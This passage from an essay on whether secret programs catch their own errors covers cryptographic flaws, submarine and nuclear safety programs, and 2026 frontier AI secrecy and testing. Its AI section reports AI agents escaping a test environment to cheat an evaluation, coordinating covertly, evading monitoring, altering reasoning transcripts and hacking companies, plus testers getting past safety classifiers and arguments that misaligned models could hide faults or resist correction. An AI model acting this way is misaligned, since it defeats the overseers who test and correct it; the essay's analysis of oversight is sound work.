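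The flaw that embarrassed the government was in another part of the chip. Two Clipper chips would not connect until each had sent the other a 128-bit block that police could use to recover the key to the call. The block held a 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was genuine. The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted key.

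Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realised that 16 bits allow only 65,536 different checksums. A user could therefore generate random blocks until the chip accepted one, after about 65,536 tries. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, but the block would be useless to the police. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the *New York Times* put the story on its front page in 1994. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology had still met its "basic design objective".

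NSA staff had briefed the panel on the block, but parts of the wider system were still unfinished, so the panel postponed its verdict on that system to a later report. It would therefore be unfair to say that the panel missed this flaw. Blaze had no access to the secret cipher, so he chose a question he could answer with the hardware alone.

His work was not entirely open review either. The NSA lent him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He had no clearance to lose, and no official had set him a question to answer. His managers at Bell Laboratories defended him even though their company was selling the product. A government could give outsiders the same freedom without publishing a design.

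### A flaw the NSA found in its own work

The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, which NIST made a federal standard in May 1993. It turns a message of almost any length into a 160-bit digest, and digital signatures are computed from the digest. Two messages with the same digest are called a collision. If a forger finds a harmless message and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the first will also be valid for the second. Finding a collision by brute force would require computing about 2^80 digests.

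In April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had discovered a "minor flaw" while continuing to evaluate the algorithm. The fix added one operation, which rotates the bits of a word by one place. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) mentions that the change improves security but does not describe the flaw. Cryptographers now call the original version SHA-0 and the corrected one SHA-1.

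Outsiders published the weakness four years after NIST's announcement. The French cryptographers Chabaud and Joux, in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, noticed that the algorithm expanded a message without mixing the 32 bit positions in each word. This let them study each position separately, with only 65,536 cases to check. Their attack needed about 2^61 computations, roughly 500,000 times fewer than brute force. SHA-1's extra shift mixes the positions, and the same method gave no advantage against it.

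In this case secret reviewers found the fault first and had it fixed within about two years of the standard's adoption. They were also correcting their own mistake, since the NSA had approved the algorithm before NIST adopted it. SHA-1 later proved weak too. Chinese cryptographers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced an actual collision in 2017.

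### Numbers that nobody could explain

The NSA's silence also led people to suspect a fault that did not exist. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations now widely used for digital signatures. The NSA had derived part of each curve from a starting number called a seed. This was meant to stop anyone from choosing a convenient curve, but an agency that knew of a secret weakness could have tried different seeds until one produced a curve with that weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from.

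Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had reason to suspect the curves, because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Two Microsoft researchers had publicly shown in 2007 how such a backdoor could work. The best available explanation for the curves was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgotten it, and amateurs spent years trying to guess the sentence.

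In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal version of its model, Claude, without mentioning the joke. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the computer's clock time on various dates in 1997 and 1998.

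*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes reproducing the result with independently written code. About half of the seeds that should have qualified are missing from the published list, and nobody knows why. Even so, two years have about 63 million seconds, and 16 candidates per second gives only about a billion choices, far too few for the one known technique that might have planted a weakness.

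Most specialists already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged public confidence in sound cryptography. A written note from 1997 would have prevented this. By the time outsiders offered a reward for the answer, Solinas had died, and the NSA employees who remembered anything about the seeds remembered it wrongly.

### What cryptography can and cannot settle

Experts working in secret were well ahead of open researchers on differential cryptanalysis and SHA-0. But the NSA employs a very large number of mathematicians, so its successes are weak evidence of what five outside reviewers can do in five weeks. The Clipper panel reached the right answer on Skipjack largely by checking those mathematicians' work. If the NSA's evaluation had been careless, the panel might have noticed that without finding any flaw it had missed.

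Open review has also missed flaws. HAWK is a public signature scheme that NIST had been considering as protection against future quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using another of the company's models had significantly weakened it. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and halved the scheme's effective key strength, after years of expert review had missed the problem. The researchers could examine HAWK with the model only because its design was public.

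Ciphers are unusually easy to review from a distance because the complete design fits into a few pages and a critic can test it on a computer. Nobody can judge a submarine's welds that way, so a secret engineering program has to build most of its checks into the organisation.

### SUBSAFE

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room, and that the spray had caused electrical trouble and shut down the reactor. The crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface, probably because moisture froze in the high-pressure air system. Some retired submariners think an electrical failure came first.

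The shipyard had received a warning about Thresher's pipe joints. During the ship's last overhaul, inspectors used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. About 14 per cent of those tested were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 bad joints may have been aboard. The inspectors had orders to test only as many joints as they could without delaying the ship.

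The Navy created the SUBSAFE program in December 1963. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that help a flooding submarine surface. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement. A separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. A third group, which also does not work for the manager, conducts audits to check whether everyone has followed the rules.

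The program requires "objective quality evidence", such as a measurement or test result that somebody else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a joint is sound does not count. If the record for a part is missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified, and the submarine may not make unrestricted dives until somebody resolves the problem.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, because the Navy had put off some of the work to get it back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed and may have had nothing to do with the parts SUBSAFE covers.

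The comparison exaggerates the program's effect because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. In the roughly 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines, one of them in a collision that better pipes would not have prevented. At that rate it would have lost about ten more in the following six decades. The improvement is still striking, although better technology and a smaller fleet must account for some of it.

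SUBSAFE did not end confusion among workers. In 1969 the unfinished submarine Guitarro sank beside its pier in California after two groups of workers, each unaware of the other, pumped water into tanks at opposite ends of the vessel.

The Soviet Navy also kept its submarines secret, but the Soviet and Russian navies have lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea since 1970. Such different records from two secretive navies are good evidence that secrecy alone does not determine how safe a program is.

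### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors designs and supervises the US Navy's nuclear power plants. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than thirty years, until 1982. The office's director now serves an eight-year term, much longer than most admirals spend in a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department. Naval Reactors is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it cannot pass a problem on to somebody else. It keeps representatives at shipyards and laboratories who report straight to headquarters, and Rickover expected them to write to him often about what was going wrong.

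The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Most of the supporting records are secret, but a large release of radioactivity in a foreign port would have been hard to hide.

Naval Reactors both builds and regulates reactors, an arrangement that worked badly in the Soviet weapons ministry. One difference is that cleared civilian experts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review its new designs. Another is that the office does not command the submarines, so refusing to let one operate does not make the office miss a deadline of its own. It is harder to say how much depended on Rickover personally, but the record has stayed good for more than forty years since he left.

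Written evidence is useful only if it is honest, so Naval Reactors also needed people to question it. In 2007 inspectors discovered that sailors on the Navy submarine USS Hampton had skipped required chemical checks on the reactor's water and forged the records. In 2014 a sailor's report exposed years of cheating on qualification exams by sailors at a nuclear training site.

### Rival laboratories

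American nuclear weapons have had a different safeguard since 1952, when the government opened Livermore as a competitor to Los Alamos. Both laboratories design warheads, so each employs people who can read the other's drawings and recognise a flawed design. The open colloquium at wartime Los Alamos had let colleagues criticise one another, but scientists at a rival laboratory also have a reason to want their criticism to succeed.

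Rivalry between laboratories helped reveal a possible measurement error in the X-ray laser program. Press reports in 1985 credited Los Alamos physicists with noticing that Livermore's instruments might be giving falsely bright readings, because material in the instruments glowed when radiation struck it. Livermore revised its results that summer. Unlike Teller's public critics, the Los Alamos physicists had both the clearance and the expertise to examine the measurements.

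Mutual review became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear test explosions. The laboratory directors now assess the weapons each year. The law also requires each laboratory to have a "red team" that looks for faults in the assessment, and it requires the Energy and Defense Secretaries to pass the directors' reports to the president unaltered. Such requirements would have helped Roy Woodruff, whose letters were not sent because his director did not want them sent.

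A National Academies committee judged in 2015 that peer review at the nuclear weapons laboratories was healthy, but that the laboratories no longer competed enough in designing weapons. The two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, also share training, customers and assumptions, so they may share blind spots. Sandia, the third laboratory, has no comparable rival.

### A board that can only recommend

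Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after years of revelations about contamination and decaying equipment at weapons plants. The president appoints its five members, and the Senate confirms them. The board's engineers have clearances and can inspect plants that handle plutonium and enriched uranium, except those run by Naval Reactors. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but it can send recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them.

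In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other materials were deteriorating in containers not meant for long-term storage. The materials had been there since production stopped at the end of the Cold War. The Energy Department accepted the board's recommendation and spent years stabilising them. Reports like this contain hardly any weapon secrets, because they can tell the public that a container is corroding without revealing the shape of a warhead.

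The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's advice is not always enough to get a problem fixed. In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos placed eight plutonium rods dangerously close together for a photograph. Feynman had gone to Oak Ridge in 1944 to stop people from stacking material too closely, which is the same hazard. The board had been warning for years that Los Alamos had weak protection against accidental chain reactions, but the plutonium work went on until the laboratory's own director halted most of it in 2013. By then, many of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such accidents had left.

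In 2018 an Energy Department order restricted the board's access to some facilities and information. The board objected publicly, and the next year Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access. A purely internal inspector might have had more trouble winning that dispute, because few legislators would have known about it.

### Independence, evidence and the power to stop

All of these checks depend on people who can see the secrets but will not be blamed for a missed deadline. The A-12 aircraft program lacked such people, as the officers who knew about the overrun were also trying to save the program. The checks also require written evidence, so that people argue about a measurement rather than someone's reputation.

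These reviewers differ most in their power to stop work. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors can keep a submarine in port, but the rival laboratories and the safety board have to persuade someone else to stop work. The record at Los Alamos suggests that lacking this power is a weakness, since the board described the problem accurately for years but could not end it.

None of these programs published its designs, but several were strong because the public had heard about earlier failures. The Navy could not hide the deaths of 129 people, and newspapers had been reporting on the weapons plants before Congress created the board. The army at Sverdlovsk also had a disaster, but officials blamed it on contaminated meat, so nobody could demand a safety program like SUBSAFE for anthrax work.

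### What secret patents did to later inventions

Even excellent internal checks cannot replace the outsiders who would have found an idea's faults by using it. Some of that loss can be measured from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders halted the applications and barred the inventors from describing their work. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

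Daniel Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) compared the secret inventions with others from the same period and technical fields, using citations in later patents to measure how much people built on each. It also compared companies that had received secrecy orders with companies that had not. Inventors built less on the secret inventions, and the affected companies moved their patenting away from those fields until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the orders had ended. The secrecy also seems to have kept the technology out of public view.

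Officials picked inventions with military value, which might have attracted fewer civilian users anyway, and comparing inventions within a field only partly corrects for this. A citation also shows that somebody used an idea, not that anyone found a mistake in it. But using published ideas can help people find mistakes. Biham and Shamir developed the first version of their attack for FEAL and then tried it on DES, which they could do only because both ciphers were public.

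### The cases nobody can count

Suppose 40 secret programs each contain a dangerous mistake. Internal reviewers quietly correct 30 of the mistakes, and the other ten cause accidents that eventually become public. A historian who knew only about the accidents would conclude that secret programs never catch their errors, although three-quarters of these programs did.

Such successes do stay hidden. IBM kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret for almost two decades. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, but their agency did not reveal it until 1997. Even the evidence from Skipjack comes from a cipher that the NSA chose to release. Blaze believed in 2011 that it was the only cipher of its type that the agency had ever designed and released.

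Failures can stay hidden as well, sometimes from the people responsible. During the Second World War, German naval officers repeatedly investigated whether the Allies could read messages from their Enigma cipher machine, and each time concluded that it was secure. One of its weaknesses, as Biham and colleagues mention, was that it never encrypted a letter as itself, which let British codebreakers discard wrong guesses. The investigators had full access to the machine and strong reasons to want the truth. The public learned of their mistake only in the 1970s, because the British had also kept their codebreaking secret.

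## How secret is frontier AI development now?

Governments ran most of the secret programs described so far, but private companies build frontier AI. As of early December 2026, most of the secrecy around it is still ordinary commercial confidentiality. The US government has added to that secrecy by testing the strongest models before release under rules it refuses to publish. Agencies also use frontier models for classified work, though public documents do not show the government developing one as a classified project.

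These forms of secrecy restrict outsiders differently. A company can let in an outside expert whenever it likes. When an agency tests models under unpublished rules, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests would catch a dangerous fault. Classification would go further, because an engineer who consulted an outsider without permission could go to prison.

### Models that stay inside the companies

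AI companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public, and may never release some of them. Researchers call this internal deployment. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

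Outsiders cannot easily check how large the gap is. Companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if the model does sensitive work for its developer, even if the public can use it too, because the same model may have much wider permissions inside the company.

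AI companies use models internally to write code, do AI research, produce training data and evaluate other models. A faulty model in one of these jobs could damage its successors, for example by spoiling their training data or skewing the safety research on them. Users of a released model may notice and publicly report its misbehavior, but usually only employees can notice a fault in a model that never leaves the company.

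The companies have disclosed some facts about their internal use of AI. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic published detailed test scores for its Mythos model before releasing it, and said that staff who used a preview version became about four times as productive on average. These disclosures cover how useful the models are, but not how long they work unattended or how much of their work a person checks.

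The law requires a little more. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state a summary every quarter. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies which facts about internal deployment a company must report or make public. A regulator may therefore know more than the public, but how much more depends largely on what each company chooses to report.

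Companies have some good reasons to keep information about their AI development secret. Disclosure could let a competitor learn of a new training run months early, or lead it to speed up its own research after learning how much computing power a rival had moved to internal work. A detailed description of safeguards could also help a thief or a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) get around them.

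### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test. OpenAI's August report showed that its monitoring had also failed to flag the agents' activity. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months and had also breached a second company.

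Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Developers have a reason to switch off some safeguards in a hacking test, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because developers can monitor a model without stopping it from trying to hack.

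In August, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than at stealing the answers. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so investigations like this depend on the company's cooperation.

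Investigators who have access to the records may still not understand them. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". Chan also said the safety tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how the companies use the model. He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not link them to a particular incident.

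In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. In such reports, OpenAI has published much that no law clearly required it to disclose. But the reports cover only the misalignment that OpenAI noticed and chose to describe, and its monitoring had already missed a large incident. Hugging Face, as a separate company, could announce the attack without OpenAI's permission.

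### Outsiders whom the companies let in

In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents internally. OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has given METR access too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For a separate report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage its work, the company gave METR existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. This check was lighter than Rein's because reviewers who read a company's documents are less likely to find a problem that nobody there has written down.

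Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers unreleased versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways to get past them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. This is good evidence that a few outsiders with privileged access can get faults fixed without publishing how the system works. It is weaker evidence about companies that never invite testers, or about systems that a company doesn't let them test.

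### The testing centre stops publishing

The American body in those tests was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. Companies let it evaluate models before release, and it published information about the models' capabilities. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) at the end of that month urged two White House officials to let the centre publish.

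The US centre for AI safety has stayed silent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, describes a unit that now has "Super Intelligence" in its name but has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to the centre's findings being altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Outsiders could judge between these views more easily if the centre were still publishing its results.

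### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave the NSA a central part in testing AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

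The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence.

But the government had stronger powers. Later in June it imposed export controls that effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, said on PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics were known. The models returned after Anthropic and the government worked on their security. Companies would presumably keep this in mind when deciding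 whether to join a voluntary review.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. It adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Secrecy about the rules makes it harder for outsiders to assess whether participation, model coverage, and review time are adequate, but it may help protect the federal systems.

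### A framework that few people have read

A White House official said on 3 August that its AI framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the testing process but not the framework, so many observers expected to read it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

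The next day, officials went over the document with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document and had declined to comment. The White House also did not answer when Semafor asked why (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

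Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks, and are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It does not clearly define either of the first two conditions. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. These are sensible precautions against theft, but if the limits apply to the developer's own staff, fewer of them will be using the model in the last weeks before release, when they might still catch a fault.

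Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so that the government would test something close to what customers will get. But a company could use a model internally for months before the review began, and a model it never planned to release might never be reviewed. A release-based review is most likely to miss the models that most worried the employees in Axios's November report.

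### Requests for publication

In August, senators asked the administration to explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release or export. Their letter, released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the White House AI framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House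 AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left those smaller companies out of their discussions.

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On 1 September it sued four government bodies to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the administration was relying on.

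The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) could learn little from the pages except that two senior White House technology officials had been involved. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told him that secret rules invite corruption as well as "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

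The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused that too. In its letter, the government said officials could not release any part of the 30 records, which totalled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. The table follows the description in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

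| Records withheld | Pages | Reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential customer lists |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |

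The reason for withholding the messages is fairly easy to understand, because a thief could use a list of early users to work out where to look for an unreleased model. The reason for withholding the framework is harder to understand, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. The rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction.

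The letter also warned of "grave damage to national security". That wording falls between the official tests for Secret and Top Secret, so it does not show which level officials had in mind. Officials had gone through the document with staff from competing companies, which makes it harder to believe that every line is dangerous. No court had ruled on these arguments when Bot Mutiny reported on them.

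Meanwhile, outsiders could not answer basic questions about the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question directly affects error detection, because British testers have found faults in American companies' safeguards.

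### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Force

*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program. The agency may already be doing more than the published order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but also praises it as smart and proactive. The article names no sources and does not explain why the government hides the work.

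If the report is right, the NSA is checking the models and has the power to stop a release. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board never had comparable power over the weapons plants. The NSA's record with ciphers shows that it also has the expertise. But nobody outside can tell what it tests for. An agency that looks mainly for hacking ability could approve a model that gives dangerous medical advice or quietly distorts safety research.

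President Trump has also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had started work by mid-October, which means the 120 days would end around mid-February 2027. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

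The government could learn from compulsory reports about accidents that companies would otherwise keep secret. Whether other companies learn from those accidents depends on what the force passes on. A report on how an AI agent broke out of its test environment could help an attacker as well as another company's safety staff, so an intelligence chief may be tempted to withhold it, as the Soviet weapons ministry withheld its Leningrad findings.

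### Is the government developing frontier AI in secret?

Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. It also directed several agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and AI technology, which the Congressional Research Service says could include joint research and development. Neither is an instruction to build a frontier model, but companies have adapted models for customers who do classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models customised for national security agencies, and Los Alamos installed OpenAI models on a supercomputer for classified research the same year.

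The lack of public evidence for a secret frontier program is only weak evidence that none exists, because the government can classify a program's existence. A program on the scale of the leading companies would be hard to hide completely, since it would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some well-known researchers. A small team secretly retraining a company's finished model would be much harder to detect.

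The nearest reported case concerns encryption. During the summer at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break it. According to VandeHei, they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. This stayed secret for months. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

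Secrecy helped here by giving the government time to prepare a warning before attackers knew where to look. But two companies had found weaknesses independently, so a foreign laboratory might have found them too, and a silence as long as the one over differential cryptanalysis would have left the public exposed.

This research took place inside private companies, where the ordinary classification rules may not apply. The United States also has no AI equivalent of Restricted Data, its special category for nuclear knowledge. This may be why the administration asked for a pause instead of ordering one. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether every company agreed.

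## What would frontier AI lose if it were developed under classification?

Some people want the government to bring the leading AI companies into one national project, guarded as closely as a weapons program, rather than have to ask them to pause dangerous work. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work, and then superintelligence, which would be far better.

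### The case for a national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was the top recommendation out of 32, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and noted a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China and little interest in regulating the industry.

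Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security, made the best-known argument for a government AGI project in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, an essay in his online series *Situational Awareness*, mainly predicts that the government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that is wise. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, with the companies merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site.

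Much of Aschenbrenner's case concerns theft. Model weights are stored in a file, and he doubts that any private company could keep it from a foreign intelligence service determined to get it. A theft would also undo the company's safety work, because the thieves could run the model without the same precautions.

He also wants to slow the race between companies. A company that stops to study a worrying test result may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. A single project with a secure lead could use some of that time for safety work. He thinks an elected government checked by courts and laws, rather than a chief executive, should control such a powerful technology. Gibbons (2026), who criticises nuclear analogies in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares the concern about one person making decisions that could harm millions.

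For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how such a project would work in practice and interviewed more than 100 specialists. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security holes that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model weights. He said managers knew about the holes and left them open for months.

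The report treats sabotage as an equally serious concern. American data centres depend on Chinese components that someone could tamper with, and an attacker who could alter the training data might plant a hidden flaw in the model. Tight security makes such tampering harder. But if a saboteur succeeds, no one on the staff knows to look for the flaw, and secrecy reduces the number of people who might come across it.

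Most of the report's sources are anonymous and some passages are redacted, so readers cannot check its claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. The general risk of theft does not depend on that claim.

Neither plan would repeat the Manhattan Project's treatment of Congress. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Harris and Harris want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI to approve risky training runs. They would protect researchers who contradict their managers, and appoint an official to watch for signs that the project was losing control of its models. That official would report to the project's leaders, who would also be responsible for winning the race. The Navy's SUBSAFE program is stricter, because its technical authority does not answer to the manager who has to deliver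 the submarine.

A government could also take over the companies without classifying their work. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs, a concern that doesn't justify hiding the technology from the public.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that secrecy would make an AGI project more dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies usually tell the public about a new capability three to nine months after they have it. He expects leaders to wait longer once AI can do much of their research, because they will fear competitors, a public backlash and being shut down.

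Under those conditions, Kokotajlo predicts, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the newest models were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. They would have to judge, for example, whether a model that behaved well was only pretending, and whether to pay for retraining that would make its reasoning easier to inspect. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

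He thinks the most likely result is that the leaders would trust a misaligned model. Some faults would lead a model to hide them or resist correction. If the model was more capable than its overseers and had wide access to the project's computers, one such fault could cause a catastrophe.

Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret but publish much of the rest. Companies would report their best internal test scores once their models passed a certain level. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and employees could criticise it in public without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the companies used internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models and making them safe.

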